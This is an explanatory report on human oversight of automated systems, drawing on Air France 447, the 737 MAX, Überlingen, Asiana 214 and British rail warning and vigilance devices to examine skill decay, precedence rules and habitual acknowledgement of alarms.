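In the part of the test closest to flight 447, the experimenters blocked the probes so that every airspeed display was wrong. They had also disabled the warnings that normally point to instrument failures. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 of them lowered the nose, which the pilot flying on flight 447 did not do. Half solved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between 4 and 13. Most of the pilots knew how to react to a stall warning, but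 many struggled to work out which instruments to believe.

During the normal parts of the flight, the experimenters asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight tended to have more stall warnings later, with a strong correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does, and lose them by thinking about something else. The correlation would also appear if less capable pilots were more easily distracted. The study identifies which skills are weak, but without earlier scores for the same pilots it can't establish how much of the weakness automation caused. All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand without a flight director, and the researchers warn that their result may not hold for pilots with less of that training.

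Two other studies found that manual handling depends on recent practice (both summarised in Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

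This is compatible with the finding that control skills survive, because pilots may well become less precise without practice and still stay within safe limits. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, and had little chance of detecting a benefit from practice without aids because so few of their pilots did it. The studies of recent practice are also observational, and pilots who choose to fly by hand may be better at it to begin with.

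### Manual flying and training for surprise

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights, citing an increase in manual handling errors, and a working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. But Casner and colleagues argue that flying by hand while following the flight director probably does not keep pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp, because its bars already show them how to steer. Their results also suggest that pilots should sometimes navigate and diagnose faults without the computer's help.

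Airline pilots do not normally fly by hand at cruising altitude, so the BEA recommended regular simulator exercises in approaching and recovering from a stall at that altitude. Air France added such a session in the summer of 2009, which covered flight in alternate law, a stall warning and a landing without airspeed readings. In the United States, since 2019, FAA rules have required airline pilots to practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, recovering from upsets (unintended extreme attitudes or speeds) and recovering from a full stall.

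Surprise is harder to reproduce. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how airlines have long injected faults into simulator sessions so that pilots learn to diagnose problems as well as to fly. But pilots arrive at a session expecting something to fail, and they often know what. The 747 pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suspected that the practice covered only a few familiar faults. The BEA asked for scenarios that include surprise, but noted that nobody had a method for verifying that a training programme suited the failures it was meant for.

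Better equipment can also reduce how much a crew has to improvise. Air France had begun fitting a newer type of probe two days before the accident, and European regulators later banned the older type from the A330. The investigators also asked regulators to consider a dedicated warning for when the computers reject the airspeed readings, and to review how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds. The crew never managed to diagnose the fault, and a message naming it could have made that diagnosis unnecessary.

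### The monitoring pilot

Crew resource management (CRM) trains pilots to use everything available in the cockpit, including the other people. It was developed partly in response to the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the deadliest in aviation history, in which junior crew were reluctant to challenge their captain. CRM teaches pilots to speak up, share their plans and check each other's actions.

Both co-pilots of flight 447 had taken these courses, but the training included nothing specific for two co-pilots flying without their captain. The monitoring pilot gave instructions that were good enough to deal with the immediate problem, but he then stopped checking whether his colleague had followed them. This differs from the familiar problem of a junior pilot who is too timid to speak.

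Air France's rules already required the monitoring pilot to watch the flight path while working through a fault. In 2010 the airline began requiring captains to name a deputy for their rest periods. The deputy sat in the left seat and monitored while the other co-pilot flew, an arrangement that gives the person in command more freedom to watch the whole situation. The term "pilot monitoring" also began to replace "pilot not flying".

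There is less evidence that crew resource management (CRM) works than its standing in aviation might suggest. The BEA found that Air France's instructors had no common standard for judging CRM, so nobody could compare crews objectively. A trainee could not fail for poor CRM unless it led to a serious technical or operational problem. Skitka's pairs had no CRM training, so her experiment cannot show whether it works. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring of the automation, but also ask whether people can get better at watching a system that seldom fails.

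### Counting practice

A regulator that relies on pilots' manual skill needs to know whether they still have it. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. Three years after encouraging more manual flying, the FAA could not tell whether its advice had made any difference. In 2022 it published an advisory circular on flight path management that covers manual flying and monitoring, but such circulars do not bind airlines.

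A binding rule on recent experience requires US airline pilots, as of 2026, to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Take-offs and landings are easy to count, but they cover only the beginning and end of a flight. The monitoring pilot of flight 447 had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his qualification current under similar requirements, but that did not prepare him for a stall at 38,000 feet.

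US nuclear regulators require more. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, about 60 hours in total. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Every year, operators must also pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

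The shift minimum has the same weakness as the landing count, since an operator can meet it by watching a reactor that runs normally. The annual test and practice with abnormal events come closer to exercising the skills an operator needs in an emergency. Gan and Gan, who model how much skill an organisation should keep in reserve, argue that practice rules should aim for a stated level of unaided performance that people can sustain until help can arrive. For the crew of flight 447, that would have meant recognising false airspeed readings and holding the aircraft steady for about a minute.

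## The Boeing 737 MAX and Überlingen accidents: who decides when person and machine disagree

On flight 447 the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to manage alone. A different problem arises when the automation keeps acting or issuing commands while a person is trying to do something else. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software acted on a false reading and the pilots could not overcome it in time. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, the automated command was correct, but one crew followed a controller's instruction instead. A rule that always favours the person, or always favours the machine, would fail in one of these two cases.

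### How Boeing relied on the pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and they can push the nose up when the wing already meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure the wing's angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

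The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not make rules, describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS operating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, act immediately and counter it without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor and then trimming by hand. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

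In its guidance, the FAA assumed "immediate action" without specifying a time in seconds. In an investigation published in 2020, the US House transportation committee put the assumed response time at four seconds. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

Based on these assumptions, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The class determines how much protection the design must have. A failure classed as catastrophic must not result from a single fault, so under that class a design that depended on one sensor would have been unacceptable. Boeing instead relied on pilots to provide protection that a second sensor could have provided.

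Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering simulator. Its staff made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and pilots responded to the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls and the falling nose. But the tests did not reproduce the false angle-of-attack reading that would set MCAS off. The pilots therefore did not face the stall warning or the conflicting airspeed and altitude displays that such a reading also causes.

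### Three crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and they trimmed it back up. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. Eventually the captain switched off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off and left it off. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

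A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as flight 610, and the same fault recurred. They asked the controller to confirm their altitude and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few, when they did not trim back far enough. They never switched off the motor, and all 189 people on board died.

Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a false angle reading and an instruction to switch off the motor and leave it off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched it off after their left sensor failed on 10 March 2019. By then the stabiliser had moved so far that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The co-pilot tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and reported that it was not working. The recorder shows two brief electric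 trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the pilots had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

The flight of 28 October shows that recovery was possible, and it is sometimes used to argue that better pilots would have survived. But the NTSB found that even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed, since they switched off the motor only after several rounds of trimming. A safety analysis has to work for the range of crews who will fly the aircraft, and the three crews each responded differently. The Ethiopian accident also shows that telling pilots about a hazard is not always enough, because that crew carried out the central step of the published procedure and still lost control.

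### Testing what people will do

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would," the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB attributed this difference to the combination of alerts. Each alert was accurate about something, but together they left the pilots with several possible procedures and no indication of which to do first. The board compared this with the stream of messages on flight 447, which had not helped the crew identify the blocked probes.

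Its seven recommendations to the FAA would require proof that pilots respond as manufacturers assume. Manufacturers that count on a prompt, correct response should consider every alert the underlying fault would set off. The FAA should also develop validated methods for checking such assumptions, make those methods part of certification, and set standards for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. In practice, checking the assumptions means putting ordinary crews in a simulator, simulating the sensor failure itself without warning, and recording how long each crew takes to respond. If some crews take 30 seconds and the aircraft becomes uncontrollable after 15, the design has to change.

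A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. Endsley, who testified to Congress about the MAX, pointed out that an international panel of regulators had also cited neglect of human factors. Because pilots in a simulator expect trouble, a response time that looks barely adequate there should count as a failure.

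### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, 20 months after regulators around the world had grounded it. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the wing's angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up with the column alone. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. The new design therefore leaves control with the pilots when the sensors disagree, which is reasonable because the aircraft needs MCAS only in unusual manoeuvres.

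The redesign also changed what pilots know. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and marketed the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes MCAS as software that worked without human supervision. Pilots could stop it, but before the first accident they did not know it existed. The manual now covers MCAS, every aircraft has a working alert for disagreeing sensors, and pilots must practise the failure in a simulator before flying the MAX. European regulators also allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. Airline pilots from several countries tried out the revised procedures before the FAA approved them.

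In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input, and it directs the FAA to require safety assessments based on realistic pilot response times. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new airliner without a modern alerting system that helps the crew to prioritise. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the two years ended. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other improvements to the whole MAX fleet, so the oldest part of the problem, too many alerts in no clear order, was only partly solved.

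### Two commands over Lake Constance

In the second kind of conflict, the machine gives commands and people carry them out. Airliners have a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and estimates how soon any of them could come dangerously close. It first announces "traffic, traffic" to alert the crew to look out and get ready. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb or descend.

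When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate the commands by radio. The first to choose "climb" sends the other a message that rules out climbing. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a tie-break based on their transponder addresses makes one of them switch. Each command is therefore safe only if the other crew carries out the opposite one.

Shortly before midnight local time on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles at about 36,000 feet. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so the onboard collision-avoidance computers instructed its pilots to descend and the Tupolev's pilots to climb. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the sequence of events.

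| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic"; the aircraft are about 10 nautical miles apart |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both crews start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
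| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

A co-pilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev pointed out that the system had issued a "climb" command. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the "climb" command, the pilot flying pulled back on the column and the descent stopped getting steeper. One second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again.

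The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was also handling a late arrival at another workstation, and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. His instruction came about a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. Even so, it might well have prevented the collision if TCAS had not existed. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so the Boeing would have passed above it by staying level. Both aircraft would also have been safe if both crews had obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

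TCAS can reverse its commands when a crew does the opposite. But to prevent the commands from switching back and forth, the version in use required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction before it would reverse them. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its commands. A later version changed this logic.

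### The precedence rule

The Tupolev's crew had received contradictory instructions. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command, but it also described keeping a visual lookout and obeying air traffic control as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and according to their airline, none had ever received a real TCAS command.

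The BFU concluded that the only sensible procedure is to obey the command at once and then tell the controller. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, rewrote its procedures accordingly. Pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, lists terrain as one of the few exceptions, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

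There are good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller. The Zurich controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and he could not see the commands TCAS had issued, so he could not know he was contradicting one. TCAS also coordinates both aircraft, whereas he was speaking to only one crew. But the rule came late. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already come within a few hundred feet of each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and ignored a TCAS command to climb.

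### Do pilots comply?

A precedence rule works only if crews follow it promptly. TCAS is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew disconnected the autopilot in about two seconds but took another 12 seconds to reach that rate.

James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar and transponder data to study how pilots near Boston responded to collision-avoidance commands, and reported in 2007 that only 13 percent of responses met the assumption. In 63 percent, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 percent they moved in the opposite direction. Many of the opposite responses probably came from pilots who could see the other aircraft and judged the command unnecessary. That judgement is usually harmless, but it is risky when a pilot has spotted the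 wrong aircraft or the other crew is obeying its own command. The data are old and come from one area, so they are weak evidence about compliance today. They do show that regulators can check an assumed response against data from routine flights instead of waiting for an accident.

Some pilots responded the wrong way simply because the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" was ambiguous. It meant that they should reduce their rate of climb or descent, but pilots could also read it as an instruction to increase the rate. A later version of TCAS replaced the command with "level off, level off".

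### Letting the machine act

Having the autopilot carry out the command is another way to prevent slow or wrong responses. Airbus introduced this on the A380 in 2009 and has since offered it on other models. When the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch, and they can still disconnect it. This removes the delay when pilots are startled and the overly sharp pull that can injure passengers. It doesn't help when the system issues no command or works from a false altitude report.

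Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can take control from the pilot. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep dive over Arizona after its student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

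Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system's designers therefore ranked its priorities: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment at which a recovery would still work, when a conscious pilot would already have pulled up. This makes unnecessary interventions unlikely, but some crashes will happen that an earlier intervention would have prevented.

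Like the fighter system, MCAS moved the controls without the pilot's approval. But the fighter system intervenes briefly, when doing nothing is almost certainly fatal, and then stops. MCAS could act repeatedly on data from a single sensor while a conscious pilot was trying to counteract it. The fighter system's task is also easier than predicting the movement of another aircraft, because the ground doesn't move.

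### Near the ground, the commands stop

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact but never issued a command. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), TCAS worked as designed. It suppresses its commands below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, and the jet was at about 450 feet when the announcement came. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) explains that the designers accepted this limit to reduce nuisance alerts near airports, where aircraft routinely pass close to each other.

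The airline had trained its crews to obey a TCAS command immediately, even against a controller's instructions, and not to manoeuvre on a traffic announcement alone. At low altitude TCAS gives announcements but no commands, so the crew could only look for the helicopter. Both pilots were busy with a turn onto the runway, and city lights behind the helicopter made it almost impossible to pick out. The announcement did not indicate where to look. Many of the airline's pilots did not know the altitude below which commands stop, so they might have taken the absence of a command as reassurance, although the investigators did not establish that this crew did.

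The NTSB simulated the encounter with ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. ACAS X announced the traffic eight seconds earlier, but it gives no commands below the same altitudes as TCAS. Lowering that limit to 300 feet in the simulation cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent. This figure applies only to this encounter and depends on the crew obeying the commands. It also leaves out the risk from additional commands on ordinary approaches, where an unnecessary climb could bring an aircraft into conflict with other traffic. Frequent false alarms teach operators to acknowledge them without thinking, as train drivers have done with warning buttons. For these reasons, the board asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit is feasible before requiring one.

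Better collision avoidance might have prevented the collision, but it was the last layer of protection. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) emphasizes airspace design and safety oversight at the FAA and the Army. A helicopter at its permitted altitude could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on that approach.

### When nobody notices the disagreement

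The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen knew that their instructions conflicted, but an operator with mode confusion does not notice any conflict. In a 1994 experiment on this problem, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 through tasks that tested their understanding of its automation. The pilots managed routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or from not fully understanding how the modes worked together, especially in unusual situations with little time.

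Sarter and Woods traced much of the trouble to automation that changes mode by itself. An autopilot may switch from climbing to level flight at a preset altitude, or change mode to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. A pilot who remembers only the last mode he selected will then have the wrong mode in mind. Small text labels at the top of the main display show the active modes, but not what the aircraft will do next.

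On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 were flying a Boeing 777 by eye towards San Francisco and were too high. The pilot flying selected a mode he expected to help him descend, but the aircraft began to climb because a higher altitude was set in the autopilot. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That combination put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode in which it no longer controlled speed, but he believed it would still keep the aircraft from slowing too much.

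No one in the cockpit noticed the falling airspeed until late in the approach. It dropped more than 30 knots below the target, and a low-speed alert sounded only about 11 seconds before the aircraft struck a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. In its 2014 report, the NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring, but it also cited the complexity of the automation and how inadequately Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it. Test pilots had already questioned the same throttle behaviour during certification of the later Boeing 787.

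The usual training remedy is to have pilots announce every mode change aloud and check it on the display, which helps only if they look. In a later simulator study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, Sarter and two colleagues tracked eye movements and found that pilots often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes. Others read a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. After Asiana, the NTSB asked for better training on the automatic throttle, more manual flying and an earlier warning when an aircraft is both low and slow. The warning is probably the strongest remedy, because it responds to the dangerous condition whatever the crew believe about the mode. A throttle that always prevented a dangerously low speed would be better still.

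### On what evidence to assign authority

Designers often justify giving a machine the final say by its overall reliability. The more relevant figure is how often it is right when the person disagrees. Suppose there are two possible actions, one of them correct, and the machine picks it with probability m and the person with probability h. If their errors are independent, then:

share of disagreements in which the machine is right = m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

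If a machine is right 99 percent of the time, a person is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the machine is right in 84 percent of their disagreements. If a particular fault lowers the machine's accuracy to 90 percent, it is right in only 32 percent of them. When its sensor failed, MCAS was wrong every time, and its record in normal flight was irrelevant. These numbers are invented, and real errors are seldom independent, but investigators can estimate the real figure from recorded disagreements. The harm from each kind of error also matters, because an unnecessary climb is far less serious than a collision.

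The case for giving the machine authority is strongest when measurements show that people respond too slowly to avoid the danger. The ground-collision system is an example, since an unconscious pilot cannot respond. But the machine also needs a way to detect false inputs, and its action should be small or brief enough for a person to recover if it is wrong. The MCAS redesign added both protections, which the original lacked.

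Giving a person authority requires evidence that they have the information they need and the time to use it. In Washington, the controller had approved visual separation, which made the helicopter's crew responsible for seeing the jet and staying clear. Visual separation relies on a pilot's statement that the other aircraft is in sight, and at night nobody can check whether the pilot is looking at the right lights.

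Two parties who must act at once and cannot confer, as at Überlingen, need a rule fixed in advance. Almost any consistent rule would have kept those two aircraft apart, but a rule has to state its exceptions beforehand, and someone has to check whether crews follow it. The data for such checks already exist. Over the two years around the collision near Washington, ground receivers recorded about 15 TCAS commands a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. The NTSB found that the national programme that pools aviation safety data was not actively monitoring these commands before the collision.

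## Train drivers' warning buttons and vigilance devices

British railways long left the final decision to the driver, whereas airline pilots must obey a collision-avoidance command. The Automatic Warning System (AWS), which spread across the network from the 1950s, brakes the train automatically unless the driver responds to its warning by pressing a button. The press is meant to show that the driver has noticed the warning. A programmer's approval of an AI agent's request serves the same purpose, and in both cases people can learn to press the button without thinking about what it means.

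### One horn for many meanings

About 180 metres before a signal, the train passes over magnets between the rails. If the signal is green, a bell sounds in the cab. If it shows anything else, a horn sounds and the driver has two or three seconds to press the button. Pressing it silences the horn, keeps the brakes off and turns a disc on the desk yellow and black. The disc, which drivers call the sunflower, stays that way as a reminder. If the driver does not press the button, the train makes an emergency stop.

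Many main lines have signals with four indications. Green means clear, two yellows mean the next signal is probably at one yellow, one yellow means the next is probably red, and red means stop. The same horn sounds for every indication except green. A driver following another train on a busy line may pass one yellow after another, pressing the button each time and rarely needing to brake hard, so the horn for a red signal sounds like one more in the series.

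McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, and 155 (56 percent) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most of them said this had happened only a few times, but about a fifth said at least monthly. The researchers also had recordings of 11 horns from a single driver's day. In seven cases the driver was pressing the button before the horn started, probably because he had seen the magnet on the track. In the other four he took 0.6 seconds on average. This is a tiny sample, but it shows why a quick, correct press is weak evidence that the driver has read the signal.

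Over the years the railway began using the horn to warn of speed restrictions and some level crossings as well as signals, but the sunflower does not show which of these set it off. McLeod and colleagues describe a stretch where the speed limit drops from 90 mph. Trains cannot reach 90 mph there, so the horn for the lower limit never requires action. If the signal just before this warning shows caution, the driver hears two horns but sees one sunflower. A driver who thinks the sunflower refers only to the speed limit may not brake for the red signal ahead, which is a form of mode confusion. One remedy is to lower the official limit to the speed trains can reach, which removes the speed restriction and its horn.

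Incident records from 1996 to 2002 fit this account. The most common reason for passing a red signal was that the driver had failed to respond to the caution signal before it, after correctly cancelling the horn. McLeod and colleagues conclude that the added meanings have increased the risk. However, they based this on drivers' reports and 20 constructed scenarios, and did not compare how often drivers passed red signals with and without the extra warnings. The drivers thought the network would be less safe if the horn were only for signals. Small pilot studies in an American locomotive simulator looked for a drop in drivers' responsiveness to repeated alarms and did not find one. Drivers clearly cancel warnings out of habit, but how many red signals they pass as a result is much less certain.

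### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997, an express from Swansea was running on the main line into London with its AWS switched off because of a fault. The driver was used to the AWS warning horn, and nothing had replaced it. He passed two caution signals without slowing down, saw the red one too late and hit a freight train at Southall. The collision killed seven people. The express also carried automatic train protection, a more advanced system that supervises speed continuously, but it was not in operation.

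On 5 October 1999, a local train leaving Paddington passed signal SN109 at red near Ladbroke Grove and collided almost head-on with an incoming express. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* puts the death toll at 31. Both drivers died, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry had to infer what the local train's driver had believed from the data recorder and the layout of the line.

The AWS on the local train was working, and the driver cancelled its horn as he approached SN109. But he was accelerating instead of braking, and he passed the signal at roughly 40 mph. The inquiry concluded that he probably thought the signal allowed him to proceed. SN109 was hard to see among the other signals on its gantry. Overhead electrical equipment blocked part of the view, the lights had an unusual layout, and low sunlight shone on them from behind the train.

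The warning horn sounds the same for yellow and red signals, so a driver who mistakes a red signal for a yellow one expects the horn, and hearing it confirms the mistake. People often cite Ladbroke Grove as a case of a driver pressing the button without thinking. He may have done so, but he could also have been listening carefully, and paying more attention to the horn would not have helped him recognise that the signal was red.

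The inquiry also found failures outside the cab. Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years, but the railway had not made it easier to see. The local train's driver had qualified only 13 days earlier, and his training had not covered the signal's history. At the control centre in Slough, the signallers saw that a train had passed a red signal but first waited to see whether it would stop, as trains usually did. They too were supervising an automated system, and had learned from experience that this alarm seldom required urgent action.

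### Braking whatever the driver has acknowledged

The railway's main remedy was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train even if the driver has cancelled the horn. It uses pairs of radio loops on the track. One pair at the signal is switched on when the signal is red, and any train that passes over it makes an emergency stop. At many signals, another pair farther back checks the train's speed. If a train covers the distance between these two loops too quickly to be able to stop in time, the brakes come on before it reaches the red signal.

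The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was a compromise between cost and protection. A minister told the House of Lords that it was effective up to about 75 mph and that engineers could extend it to 100 mph (Hansard, 2000). It could be in place much sooner than full automatic train protection. The local train at Ladbroke Grove was well within the system's speed range, but the Southall express was going too fast. The Independent reported evidence to the Southall inquiry that TPWS would not have prevented the crash there, because of the train's speed and because the red signal was too close to the freight train.

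Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff, who led the Southall inquiry, reported jointly on train protection in 2001, when drivers were passing more than 500 red signals a year. They endorsed the government's plan to install TPWS across the network by the end of 2003. The Rail Safety and Standards Board later estimated that the risk from trains passing red signals had fallen by more than 80 percent within the decade. That figure comes from a risk model, and better signals and driver training contributed to the fall as well as TPWS.

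An automatic stop can still go wrong if the driver misunderstands it. McLeod and colleagues describe a driver who passes a red signal and does not notice the TPWS light when the brakes come on. He assumes that the older warning system has braked the train for no good reason, so he resets it and drives on towards whatever the signal was protecting. British rules therefore require the driver to speak to the signaller after a TPWS stop before moving the train. The signaller can see where the other trains are and does not share the driver's mistaken belief.

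### Checking that the driver is awake

AWS and TPWS respond to signals, but some lines have no signals at dangerous points. Tram drivers mostly drive on sight, as bus drivers do. Early on 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a 20 km/h curve near the Sandilands stop at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven of its 69 passengers. According to *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the tram would have overturned at any speed above 49 km/h.

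Before the curve, the driver had almost nothing to do for about 49 seconds on straight track through dark tunnels, the longest such stretch on the network. He had driven round the curve at least 693 times in under two years. RAIB concluded that he had most likely lost awareness of the driving task and possibly fallen into a microsleep, a few seconds of sleep. He may then have been confused about where he was.

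The tram had a dead-man's handle, which the driver has to keep pressed down. If he lets go, a warning sounds for four seconds and the tram then brakes. The handle was working that morning, and the driver evidently kept it pressed. London Trams now requires that holding the handle down take between 5.5 and 8.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 560 to 870 grams, so the weight of an arm may be enough. At Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a train driver is thought to have had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal down until the train overturned. A dead-man's control detects a driver who has fallen away from it, but it may miss one who is asleep or dead in the seat.

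A timed vigilance device sounds an alert if the driver does nothing for a set time, and brakes the train unless the driver responds. South Yorkshire's trams had an interval of 60 seconds, which their operator planned to cut to 30. In the 49 seconds without a control movement before the Sandilands derailment, a 60-second timer that restarted with the driver's last movement might not have sounded, but a 30-second timer would have sounded once. Even then, a driver could have responded and drifted off again before the curve. Shorter intervals catch more lapses, but they also require more presses, and the AWS button shows how easily a frequent press can become a habit.

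In 2017 the Croydon tramway installed Guardian, a camera system that watches the driver for closing eyes and signs of distraction. It sounds an alarm and shakes the seat, but it does not brake the tram. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2020), a letter from the rail regulator to the accident investigators, explains why. Guardian had no formal safety rating, so a system linking it to the brakes could not have been certified. It also could not always tell an inattentive driver from one who had good reason to look to the side for some time, for example at a pedestrian. Heavy braking was already the largest source of harm to passengers on the network, so false alarms that braked the tram could have injured people.

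| Device | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-man's handle or pedal | A driver who lets go | A sleeping or unconscious driver whose weight holds it down |
| Timed vigilance device | A driver who does not respond within the interval | Shorter lapses, and drivers who respond out of habit |
| Eye-tracking camera | Closed eyes, or eyes turned away for too long | A driver who looks ahead but is thinking of something else |
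| Speed check at a fixed place | A tram going too fast there, whatever the reason | Any danger elsewhere, such as a person on the track |

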